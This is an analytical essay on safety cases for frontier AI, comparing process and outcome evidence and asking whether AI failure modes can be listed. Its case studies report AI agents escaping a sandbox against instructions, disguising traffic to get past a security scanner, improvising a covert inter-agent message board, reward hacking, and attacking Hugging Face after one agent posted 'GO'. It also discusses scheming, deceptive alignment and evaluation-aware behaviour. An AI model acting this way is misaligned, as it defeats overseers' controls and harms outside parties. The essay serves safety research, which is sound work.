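# Process-based and outcome-based safety cases for AI whose failure modes cannot be listed

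## What does a safety case have to show?

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that people can use a system safely enough in a stated context. Companies that operate nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write safety cases to satisfy a regulator, or their own management, before they build or run something dangerous. Since 2024, researchers, governments and several developers have adopted the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

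A safety case can use evidence about how people designed, trained and checked the system, or about what the finished system does. Engineers normally want both. For frontier AI, the evidence about behaviour is incomplete because one model serves many users on open-ended tasks. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, judged it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario one at a time. If nobody can list the ways a system might fail, nobody can design tests for all of them. Whether evidence of careful development can replace the missing tests depends on what a safety case has to establish.

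### From rules to arguments

The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally meant following fixed design rules. As Buhl and colleagues recount, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole.

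One of those accidents was the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which destroyed a North Sea oil platform and killed 167 people, according to the British safety regulator HSE. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first, which was that regulation should require each operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Parliament's regulations followed in 1992, and operators finished implementing the new regime in November 1995, as *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) reported. The trade magazine Offshore Engineer later wrote that the weakness of the older approach was that an operator can satisfy the letter of the rules and do nothing more.

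Standards for military equipment made the same change. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* explains that the UK defence standard of 2005 moved away from mandating specific processes and towards having suppliers justify their systems with safety cases. In that field, at least, safety cases were introduced to replace prescribed processes, so a safety case that rested on process alone would partly reverse the change.

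There is little empirical evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, as Buhl and colleagues concede, though they note that most practitioners consider them effective. They also report the complaint that a weak case gives false assurance. Safety engineers call a bad safety case "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided.

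### The four parts

AI researchers usually take their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), a later issue of the same defence standard. The standard required a contractor to supply a structured argument and evidence that made a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system was safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

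Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", for instance as a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event killing 1,000 people or more. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, with reasons why the objective is met if all of them are true. The evidence is the observable facts that support the smallest claims. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, such as which version of the system is used, who can use it, with which safeguards and for how long. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

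The objective of a safety case must concern outcomes, as in "the system is safe enough." Claims that the design adheres to safety standards, or that the developer tested the system with the best available techniques, don't qualify as objectives. A developer may use both as evidence, but then has to explain why following the standard or running the tests implies an acceptable risk.

### A small example

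In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety case for an AI coding agent that writes software and submits it for inclusion in a product. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that share a workspace with people, such as in car factories, and wants an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' code.

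The objective is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products the agent helped make. The objective covers every configuration of the agent that RobotCorp runs during those three months. A configuration is a model version, the software around the model, and a set of permissions. A narrower claim further down, that the company's checks catch harmful code, applies to only one specified configuration. If RobotCorp changes any part of that configuration, the agent may only propose code, not merge it into the product, until the company has validated the new configuration.

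The argument starts by dividing the permitted risk. Harms that involve human malice receive 1 in 20,000, harms from the agent's mistakes 1 in 40,000, and harms from scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues an aim that the company did not intend, another 1 in 40,000:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

The total is a valid upper limit only if every harmful scenario falls under at least one heading. Dividing harms into those with malice and those without it meets that condition by definition. At lower levels, the case divides harms by the route they take, which meets the condition only if someone knows all the routes.

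One way the agent could cause harm is by sabotaging the robots' code. RobotCorp argues that the agent lacks the ability to scheme, that physical limits on the robot prevent harm even when the code is bad, and that oversight catches harmful code before it enters the product. Barrett and colleagues expect to drop the first of these, an inability argument, from future versions. For oversight, RobotCorp claims that the checks stop at least a proportion E of harmful changes, against an adversary who codes as well as the company's best reviewer and has read the whole review process. A supporting claim covers attacks that the agent assembles from several changes, each harmless alone. To support it, engineers would plant such attacks across two to five code changes and record how many the analysis finds, how often it raises false alarms and how long detection takes.

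That completes the chain from top claim to evidence, but Barrett and colleagues mark nearly all the evidence for the oversight claim as still to be gathered and have set no value for E. They also list the lack of any derivation for the 1-in-10,000 target as an open defeater, a specific doubt that would undermine a step of the case if true. Their fictional decision-maker uses the draft to decide whether to fund more work, not whether to deploy the agent.

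### Two kinds of evidence

Process evidence is about how people designed, trained, reviewed and checked a system. Outcome evidence, which can come from tests, analysis or use, is about what the finished system does. By these definitions, the evidence Barrett and colleagues plan to collect divides as follows.

| Planned evidence | Kind |
|---|---|
| Share of planted multi-part attacks that the analysis catches | Outcome |
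| A take-down drill: engineers trigger a real alarm and time how long the agent takes to suspend | Outcome |
| A record of where each piece of outside software came from and who vouched for it | Process |
| A log of every change to the agent's configuration | Process |
| Results of validating the agent again after each change | Outcome |
| A trial of how many faults reviewers catch with and without the agent's own explanation of its code | Depends on where the system ends |
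| Repeated attempts by a red team to get harmful code past the automated checks | Outcome, but its worth depends on process evidence |

The reviewer trial is ambiguous because RobotCorp's code review is both a control on the agent and a step in making a robot. Barrett and colleagues define the system as the agent and its controls, so the trial shows how part of the system behaves. For a factory that buys the robot, the same trial shows how the manufacturer checked its product, which makes it process evidence. A safety case has to define the system's boundary before anyone can classify its evidence.

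*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a "mechanistic" category for evidence from inside a model that explains its behaviour. This counts as outcome evidence, even though it involves no behavioural test, because it comes from analysis of the finished system and bears on what that system will do.

The red team is the hardest case. A red team is a group that tries to defeat a system's safeguards, and a report that the group failed is outcome evidence. But either excellent safeguards or an incompetent red team could produce that report. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this point about every search that finds nothing. Trusting the result requires a positive argument that the search was reliable, for example that the red team was capable and had good incentives. In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) asked similar questions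 about ordinary software testing: whether the testers were independent of the designers, whether they generated test cases systematically, and whether they could trace each test to a safety requirement. Under RobotCorp's plan, the company tells its red team which attempts the checks rejected and lets it try again. If the team still fails, the result is more informative than it would be without that feedback.

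An AI system can also produce evidence about itself. Barrett and colleagues point out that tests written by the coding agent would support the claim about oversight, even though that agent is the system under suspicion. They give such evidence no weight unless someone establishes the result independently, so whether a test result counts depends on how the test was produced.

Process evidence therefore has a place in almost any safety case, if only to show that the outcome evidence deserves trust. Feakins and colleagues want it to have a larger role. They criticise safety cases for frontier AI for relying on tests after development and neglecting earlier decisions. Aircraft are safe to fly, they argue, because engineers made certain choices throughout development, not because test flights end without a crash. This position is compatible with that of Buhl and colleagues, who insist that a safety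 case make claims about outcomes but accept documentation of a company's processes as evidence. However, the aircraft comparison draws on a field where engineers understand how particular design choices prevent particular failures, and AI developers understand this much less well.

### Three uses of "process-based"

A "process-based" safety argument can be any that rests on evidence about development. Engineers often use the term more narrowly. In *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument*, Joyce, Millet and colleagues (2023) contrast a "process" argument, which shows compliance with a standard, with a "product" argument, which explains how the design controls risk.

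It can also describe regulation that prescribes management duties. The 2007 Ministry of Defence standard gave contractors many such duties, including appointing a project safety manager, setting up a safety committee, keeping a hazard log and showing that the people doing safety work were competent. An inspector can check all of these without knowing how often the equipment fails. The standard also required a safety case, so a regulator can impose management duties and still require an argument about outcomes.

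In machine learning, "process-based" and "outcome-based" usually describe training. Developers using process supervision train an AI system by judging its steps or plans, while those using outcome supervision judge only its final results. Records of such training would be process evidence in a safety case, but a training method is neither an argument for safety nor a legal duty. In training, "outcome" means the answer to a task, whereas in a safety case it means harm in the world.

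### What "substitute" could mean

Suppose a safety case claims that, in a stated context, the probability of an unacceptable outcome is below some threshold. An unacceptable outcome is a harm that the case must show to be sufficiently unlikely. Suppose also that nobody can list all of the system's failure modes, the ways it can go wrong and lead towards such a harm, and that no one has thought of some of them. Whether process evidence can then substitute for the missing outcome evidence depends on what "substitute" means.

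It may mean that process evidence makes the outcome claim probable. Since the top claim of a safety case concerns outcomes, this is the meaning the case itself needs. Write S for "the system is safe enough" and E for the record of a good process. By Bayes' theorem,

P(S | E) / P(not S | E) = [P(E | S) / P(E | not S)] × [P(S) / P(not S)]

The record helps only to the extent that it is more likely to accompany a safe system than an unsafe one. If developers of unsafe systems would produce almost the same paperwork, the first ratio on the right is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Habli and colleagues saw a "large inductive gap" here in conventional software, because good tools and methods do not necessarily deliver the required failure rate. They proposed narrowing the gap with an explicit argument about the product, using process evidence to show that the product evidence is trustworthy.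 Their proposal uses process evidence to support outcome evidence and leaves open whether it could ever replace it.

"Substitute" may instead mean that an assurer, the person or body that judges whether a safety case is good enough, can inspect only the process. Decades ago, software standards began requiring developers to follow a defined process because nobody could demonstrate very low failure rates before release. Habli and colleagues note that the aviation standard DO-178B included a warning that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate. Having nothing else to inspect does not make the available evidence stronger. The assurer can still reject the case, or accept it for a narrower scope, such as one application instead of general release.

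Lastly, it may mean that following the process satisfies a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable steps to protect others. Under the Ministry of Defence standard, the ministry would meet this duty by ensuring that no risk was unacceptable and reducing the remaining risks as far as was reasonably practicable. According to the standard's preface, compliance did not in itself relieve anyone of legal obligations. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use a safety case after the fact to judge whether a developer had been negligent. A developer might pass that test and still have released a dangerous system, because a finding that it acted reasonably on what it knew does not make unforeseen failures less likely.

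## Can the failure modes of advanced AI be listed in advance?

Engineers have listed failures systematically since around 1950, when space flight and new military systems created risks they wanted to analyse before an accident. The list can be nearly complete for a machine with known parts and a defined job. With a general-purpose AI model, it is easier to list the harms to avoid than the ways they might happen. A developer's list may omit failures that someone could have foreseen as well as ones that nobody could have, and two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 included both kinds.

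### Working up and working down

A syringe pump delivers a drug to a patient at a set rate. Running at the wrong rate is a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two standard ways of connecting a hazard with its causes.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail (a valve can stick, a resistor can go open circuit) and traces the effect of each failure on the whole pump. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from a hazard, such as the pump running at the wrong rate, and traces its causes, and their causes in turn, back to basic faults such as the sticking valve.

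A fault tree also records which faults cause harm only in combination. Suppose an overdose requires the motor controller to fail, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per use, and a separate cut-off to fail as well, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the probability of both is

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

If a single power surge can disable both parts, multiplying their separate failure probabilities gives the wrong answer, and the true probability that both fail may be far higher. Engineers call the loss of both parts to one event a common cause failure.

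Most hazards have several routes leading to them. Write R1 to Rn for the routes that the analysts have found and U for any route they have missed. Then

P(overdose) ≤ P(R1) + … + P(Rn) + P(U)

Analysts can estimate the probability of each route in the tree, but the tree puts no limit on P(U). They need a separate reason to believe that P(U) is small.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is one way to look for missing routes. A team goes through the design with prompts such as "omission", "too much" and "other than", and asks whether each flow could depart from the design in that way. For the pump, these prompts lead the team to consider delivery of no drug, too much drug and the wrong drug.

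### Why the list for a pump is nearly complete

Engineers can argue that P(U) is small for a pump because they know its parts and how those parts fail. They also have a specification, which defines what counts as a deviation, and they know roughly where hospitals will use it.

Even so, the list is not quite complete. A self-driving car can crash with every component working as designed, because it has met a situation its designers didn't consider. Carmakers now have a separate standard for this problem. McDermid and colleagues also mention an electric motor that one of them helped to assess before anyone had decided which vehicle it was for. A car might have one motor on the rear axle, one at each wheel, or some other arrangement, so covering all the possible uses was harder than analysing one actual design.

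A general-purpose model is in the same position as that motor, but it has far more possible applications. Its parts are numerical weights, often billions of them, and an analyst can't trace the effect of one "failed" weight the way they could trace the effect of a stuck valve. Researchers do know some general kinds of failure, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended, and distributional shift, in which a model meets conditions unlike those of its training. McDermid and colleagues compare these to the physics of failure, the general mechanisms that cause things to break. Just as an engineer can't predict which bolt will crack from knowing that metal fatigues, researchers can't list a model's specific failures from knowing these general kinds.

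A model also has no specification in the engineer's sense. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec with objectives such as benefiting humanity and reflecting social norms, but a HAZOP team could do little by applying guide words such as "too much" or "other than" to those objectives. McDermid and colleagues think the idea of a deviation works for conventional systems because those systems have a tight scope. They leave open how it would apply to general-purpose AI, which they describe as beyond the reach of established analysis methods.

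The environment a frontier system operates in is also open-ended. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that what a system can do depends on its prompts, the tools connected to it and the other software around it. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and there is no standard method for listing everything a system depends on.

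The set of routes from such a model to harm is therefore open, meaning that nobody can list them all. How open it is depends on the deployment. A developer who gives the model one task, a fixed set of tools and no network access restores some of the conditions that make the pump analysable.

### Few outcomes, many routes

Unacceptable outcomes are easier to list because analysts can define them without specifying their causes. In the RobotCorp example, any death counts as unacceptable harm, so analysts can list death without knowing how a robot might cause it. They then have an outcome to detect and block, and the top of a fault tree, even if many of the branches below it are missing.

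Developers' published lists are less clearly organised. McDermid and colleagues summarise an early version of OpenAI's framework, which named four catastrophic risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Several of these are capabilities, which do not necessarily lead to harm. For example, an autonomous model might gather resources to attack a power grid or to search for signs of cancer. A safety case that starts from capabilities has to connect them to outcomes.

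People can also disagree about which outcomes belong on the list. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who would decide. They point out that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could cause psychological harm that definitions of catastrophe leave out. So a list of outcomes may be short only because its writers set a high threshold for harm.

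### "Cannot be listed" and "was not listed"

A failure may be missing from a developer's analysis because nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, or because someone had foreseen it, perhaps even seen it happen, and the developer left it out or did not act on it. Only the first case is a limit on what safety analysis can achieve. Better record-keeping, clearer responsibility or a more careful reading of other people's research could fix the second.

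After an accident, it is hard to tell whether the failure had been listed in advance, because almost any failure fits under some earlier heading. "The model may do something its operators don't want" covers everything, but it is too vague for anyone to have designed a test or a safeguard around it. A failure can fairly be counted as listed if a record from before the accident described it specifically enough for someone to act on it.

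The answer can depend on how specifically a failure is described. A list may have included "the agent gets out of its test environment" for years, even though nobody had listed the particular steps one agent took to get out.

### OpenAI's long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes problems with an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Employees then used it on a limited, monitored basis, and it behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

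In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public benchmark for training small language models quickly, and instructed it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model followed those instead, spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated computer environment it ran in) and posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was sending and openly wrote that this was to get past the scanner.

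OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of each action alone. After testing these changes, it restored limited access. Several weeks later, the company had seen no further serious circumvention.

OpenAI correctly concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", but this doesn't show that these particular behaviours were impossible to anticipate. The sandbox restricted external access, so someone had already thought of that outcome. The new factor was the model's persistence. The company had designed its evaluations around models that stopped when they met an obstacle, but had built this one to keep going. A tester who asked what longer sessions would change might have predicted that the model would keep trying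 until it found a way out. It would have been much harder to predict that a conflict between two sets of instructions would provide the motive.

The retest is weaker evidence than it may look. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had already misbehaved, so the retest covered only failures already on the list. OpenAI found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. It judged all the missed actions to be of low severity, but one was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage because it timed out before it ran.

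### The Hugging Face incident

On the day OpenAI published that account, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in ExploitGym, an internal evaluation of how well models find and exploit software weaknesses. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so it was relying on the isolation of the test environment to prevent harm.

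The isolation failed when agents that should have worked separately began leaving one another messages in a service that supplied software packages to their sandboxes. They shared ways of reaching the internet and then searched outside systems for answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises examining the agents' conduct. In a summary of that work, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents used the message board.

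OpenAI's technical report of 26 August contains much evidence about what people knew beforehand. OpenAI explains that the network controls existed to prevent unauthorised outbound activity, so escape onto the internet was a listed outcome. The company had also studied reward hacking for about a decade. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to compromise the package service because it couldn't complete its task without internet access. The first message to other agents followed on 12 May. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden access.

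On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity knocked the service offline, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI removed the credentials involved, blocked the route it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Leaders of the response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. By 8 July, agents had rebuilt it and were back on the internet.

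Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's report that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes much of this in its own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), accepting that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

| Part of the incident | Evidence from before 8 July | Classification |
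|---|---|---|
| Agents look for answers instead of solving the task | Years of research on reward hacking | Foreseen |
| Agents reach the internet from a closed environment | Controls against it; actual cases in May | Foreseen, then observed |
| Agents in separate tests exchange messages | Staff saw it in late May and again in June | Observed, but not acted on |
| Agents learn to improvise communication channels during training | Signs in training records, which OpenAI reviewed for this only afterwards | Discoverable |
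| Agents use particular flaws in outside software | The flaws themselves were unknown | Type of route foreseeable, details not |
| Agents adopt one another's goals and attack an outside company over a check that did not exist | No prior warning in OpenAI's reports | Closest to unlistable |

The last row concerns the agents' motives. According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating. They had read the public description of ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so their further efforts gained them nothing. Some agents recognised that attacking a third party was probably unauthorised but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part. An analyst in June would have been very unlikely to list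 this chain of events.

An expert's surprise supports the same conclusion. One of the outside investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "absolutely wild" and listed what had surprised them about it. But the incident as a whole can surprise an expert even when most of its parts were familiar.

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Each of these had appeared by the end of May. Unlike the two faults in the pump, they were not independent, so they were more likely to occur together. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were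 also more likely to find the board the longer they worked, and hard tasks kept them searching, which led them to each other. An analyst with the records from May could have identified this connection as a common cause.

OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run on these evaluations. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That probably overstates how well the system would have worked at the time, since OpenAI improved its detection of this type of behaviour after studying the incident. Even so, the decision to leave these evaluations unmonitored can't be explained by a failure that was impossible to imagine.

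### Repeating the analysis

If much of the Hugging Face incident was foreseeable, better use of existing methods might have prevented it. Feakins and colleagues argue that developers of frontier AI should use established hazard analysis methods from the start of design until they retire the system, repeating the analysis as they learn more. Developers would first try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce the risk from whatever remained. They would keep a hazard log that assigned each item to someone, and a named risk owner would decide whether to accept the residual risk.

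Their worked case starts from the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that claim, they consider two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and the model's ability to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, they argue that controls during development, deployment and later operation keep the risk acceptable, citing existing research as evidence.

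Feakins and colleagues also describe reducing the weapons risk in steps. Training datasets are too large for developers to remove all the dangerous information in them. Developers can train the model on people's ratings of its answers so that it refuses harmful requests, but this method is imperfect and may make the model more sycophantic. The risk owner has to decide whether to accept that side effect. Developers can then lower the remaining risk by training the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. An auditor can follow each step and see what the developer knew when it made the decision.

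Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the case covers "two of many" hazardous events. That is reasonable for an illustration, but a longer version would have the same gap. Controlling every identified hazard shows that the system avoids catastrophe only if the developer has identified every hazard that matters. The safety case needs a separate claim that the developer has done so, and the evidence would mostly concern process: who searched for hazards, what methods they used, and how independent they were of the people who built the system. Feakins and colleagues accept that it's currently unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify, and they expect many quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI. Habli co-wrote both this paper and the one that describes general-purpose AI as beyond established analysis. The two positions are compatible if hazard analysis is worth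 doing even when it can't be finished.

The OpenAI cases give Feakins and colleagues some support. A hazard log with a named owner might have alerted the people who restarted the evaluations on 7 July to what had been observed in late May. OpenAI handled its long-running model much as Feakins and colleagues recommend. It found failures during limited use, added them to its tests and only then restored access.

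Ziosi and colleagues have reviewed where this kind of risk management falls short for frontier AI, and they sort the problems by type. They class two failures as shortcomings in implementation. Developers don't consistently consider foreseeable misuse, and they concentrate on a model's capabilities and tendencies while paying less attention to how people configure and connect it. The Hugging Face incident is a good example of the second failure. Its causes included a shared software service, unusually long working time and missing monitors, all features of the set-up around the model.

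Ziosi and colleagues also identify problems that challenge the established methods themselves, including unprecedented events and the complex interactions and unknown risks that existing techniques capture poorly. Engineers developed methods such as HAZOP and FMEA for "bounded, deterministic systems". Published taxonomies of AI risks reduce blind spots but can seem more complete than they are. Databases of past AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that attracted attention, and they can't include incidents that haven't happened. Ziosi and colleagues offer no solutions to these problems.

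Repeating the analysis helps with unprecedented failures only after they start to appear. Someone has to notice the first instance, and it has to be mild enough to leave time for a correction. OpenAI used such an opportunity with its long-running model but missed another between May and July. Developers can't count on getting this opportunity, because a new model may fail in a way that earlier models never did. The long-running model, for example, kept trying where its predecessors had stopped. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

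## Is the best listed option the best option?

A team that compares five designs and picks the safest does not know whether a sixth, which it never considered, would have been safer. Similarly, a team that lists a system's failures and controls each of them cannot conclude from this that the system is safe, because the list may be missing some failures. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have studied inferences from listed possibilities to unlisted ones, mostly without AI in mind.

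Let X be all the options there are, and let A be the finite set that someone has listed. Write v(a) for how good option a is. Because A is finite, it has at least one best member, a*, for which

v(a*) ≥ v(a) for every a in A

This puts no limit on the value of an option outside A. To conclude that a* is the best option in X, the team needs another premise, which links the list to the whole space:

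v(x) ≤ v(a*) for every x in X that is not in A

When an engineer chooses among the four bolt sizes that a supplier stocks, this linking premise holds automatically, because A and X are the same set. If X is an open space, which nobody can list completely, the premise needs separate support. For example, thermodynamics limits the efficiency of any heat engine working between two given temperatures. If an engine comes close to that limit, the engineer knows that no unlisted design can be much more efficient between those temperatures.

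When a safety case relies on a list of failures, its linking premise is that the unlisted failures, taken together, are improbable enough. Engineers can argue this for a syringe pump.

Overlooking a better design does not make the chosen design less safe, but if the team overlooks even one failure, its claim that the system is safe may be false.

### Small worlds

The standard theory of rational choice takes the list of options as given. Its best-known version is in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), by the statistician Leonard Savage. A person chooses among acts, each of which leads to a definite outcome in every possible state of the world. Savage proved that if the person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, such as preferring A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, then they choose as if maximising expected utility, which means weighting the value of each outcome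 by a probability and picking the act with the highest total.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, illustrate such a choice with a conservationist who may release a moth in the hope that it will eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers two states, one in which a released moth eats the cactus and one in which it doesn't, and gives the first a probability of 0.9. Suppose she values getting rid of the cactus at 10, a thriving cactus at 0, and a thriving cactus plus a wasted effort at −1. Releasing the moth then has an expected utility of

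0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.9

Leaving things as they are has an expected utility of 0, so she releases the moth. But the moth might also eat native plants and become a pest itself. Suppose this has a probability of 0.05 and a value of −200, and she scales down the other two probabilities to make room for it:

0.95 × 8.9 + 0.05 × (−200) ≈ −1.5

Releasing the moth is now worse than doing nothing, although her first calculation contained no mistake. (When Australians released such a moth in the 1920s, it did eradicate the cactus. Some of the country's other attempts at biological pest control ended badly.)

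Savage knew about this limit. He compared his theory to the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that looking before leaping is always feasible in a small world, while a large world has some bridges that people can't cross before they reach them. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage's son quotes his father's admission that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" or play chess on the "look before you leap" principle.

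Savage's theorem therefore guarantees that a consistent person's choices fit together, whatever states that person has listed, but it provides no way to test whether a problem is small enough for the list to be trustworthy. Unlike a general-purpose AI model, a syringe pump comes close to being a small world, for the same reasons that its failures can be listed.

### Rational procedures

Chess is hard to plan because its rules define far more possible games than anyone could work through, whereas a picnic is hard to plan because nobody can list everything that could happen. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon dealt mainly with problems like chess in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976).

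In Simon's terms, behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the person's goals within the limits of the situation, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. An observer needs to know the goal and the situation to judge whether a choice was substantively rational, and how the person reached the choice to judge whether it was procedurally rational.

One of Simon's examples is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion possible trips. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems should describe efficient ways of finding good answers, since nobody could compute the best one. Mathematicians have since found provably shortest trips through tens of thousands of cities. They proved that no trip could be shorter than a certain length, so they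 didn't have to list every trip. That proof is a linking premise, and it was possible because the problem defines exactly what counts as a trip.

Businesses seldom have such a proof. Simon helped devise a rule for setting a factory's production levels. The rule assumed that costs followed a quadratic formula so that a computer could find the optimum. He claimed only that the best decision in the model would be a good decision in the factory, and he insisted that users justify the cost formula in each application. He considered a decision acceptable if it was better than the one managers would have made without the model. A factory can check that by comparing its costs before and after adopting the rule.

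Simon's distinction explains why a team that deliberated well deserves credit even when the result is bad. But Simon gives no general reason to expect appropriate deliberation to keep harm below a stated level. In his examples, people learn which procedures work by using them and seeing the results.

### The best of a bad lot

Scientists often conclude that a theory is true because it explains the evidence better than any rival. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. An assurer might use it on clean test results. She considers two explanations, that the system is safe and that the tests were too easy. She rules out the second and concludes that the system is safe. But she may not have thought of a third explanation, such as that the system recognised the tests and behaved differently.

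Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which he co-wrote, explains that people can choose only among explanations they have come up with, so they also need the premise that no explanation they haven't thought of is as good. The linking premise makes the same claim about designs.

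Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, split van Fraassen's argument into two premises. The ranking premise is that scientists can reliably tell which of their theories is most likely to be true, but not how likely it is. The no-privilege premise is that they have no reason to think the truth is among the theories they have generated. Believing the best theory would then be like believing that Jones will win the Olympics because he is the fastest miler in Britain.

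Lipton rejects this conclusion. He argues that a scientist can ensure the truth is among her candidates without considering every possible theory, because she can compare a theory with its negation. One of the two must be true, and if she ranks reliably, she can tell which. An assurer could likewise compare "the system is safe enough" with "the system is not safe enough", which cover every possibility without a list of failures.

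To compare that pair, though, the assurer has to judge how probable her evidence would be if the system were unsafe. Write E for the evidence, S for "the system is safe enough", F1 to Fn for the listed ways of being unsafe, and U for being unsafe in some other way. If these don't overlap, then

P(E | not S) = P(E | F1) P(F1 | not S) + … + P(E | Fn) P(Fn | not S) + P(E | U) P(U | not S)

The last term represents how an unsafe system would perform on the tests if its fault were one that nobody has described. Lipton can ignore this difficulty because the sceptic he is answering already accepts that scientists rank reliably. An assurer can't assume the same about their own rankings, because the safety case also has to establish that the assurer is reliable.

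Lipton's other argument is more useful here. Scientists judge new theories using theories they already accept, so their judgements are reliable only if those background theories are roughly true. But the background theories won earlier comparisons of the same kind, so scientists who rank reliably must already have thought of roughly true theories. That contradicts the no-privilege premise. It also explains why an engineer who relies on well-tested knowledge of motors and valves is confident that she has found nearly all the ways a pump can fail. Lipton accepts that scientists can still fail to think of the truth in a particular case.

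He adds a thought experiment about two isolated scientific communities that have been equally good at ranking theories, though one was lucky enough to generate true theories and the other generated only wildly wrong ones. The communities would not be equally good at judging the next theory, because reliability depends on what people believe as well as how they came to believe it. Likewise, if two assurance teams followed the same procedure with equal care, one could still be far better at recognising a dangerous model because it understood models better, and an auditor who looked only at the procedure would give both teams the same mark.

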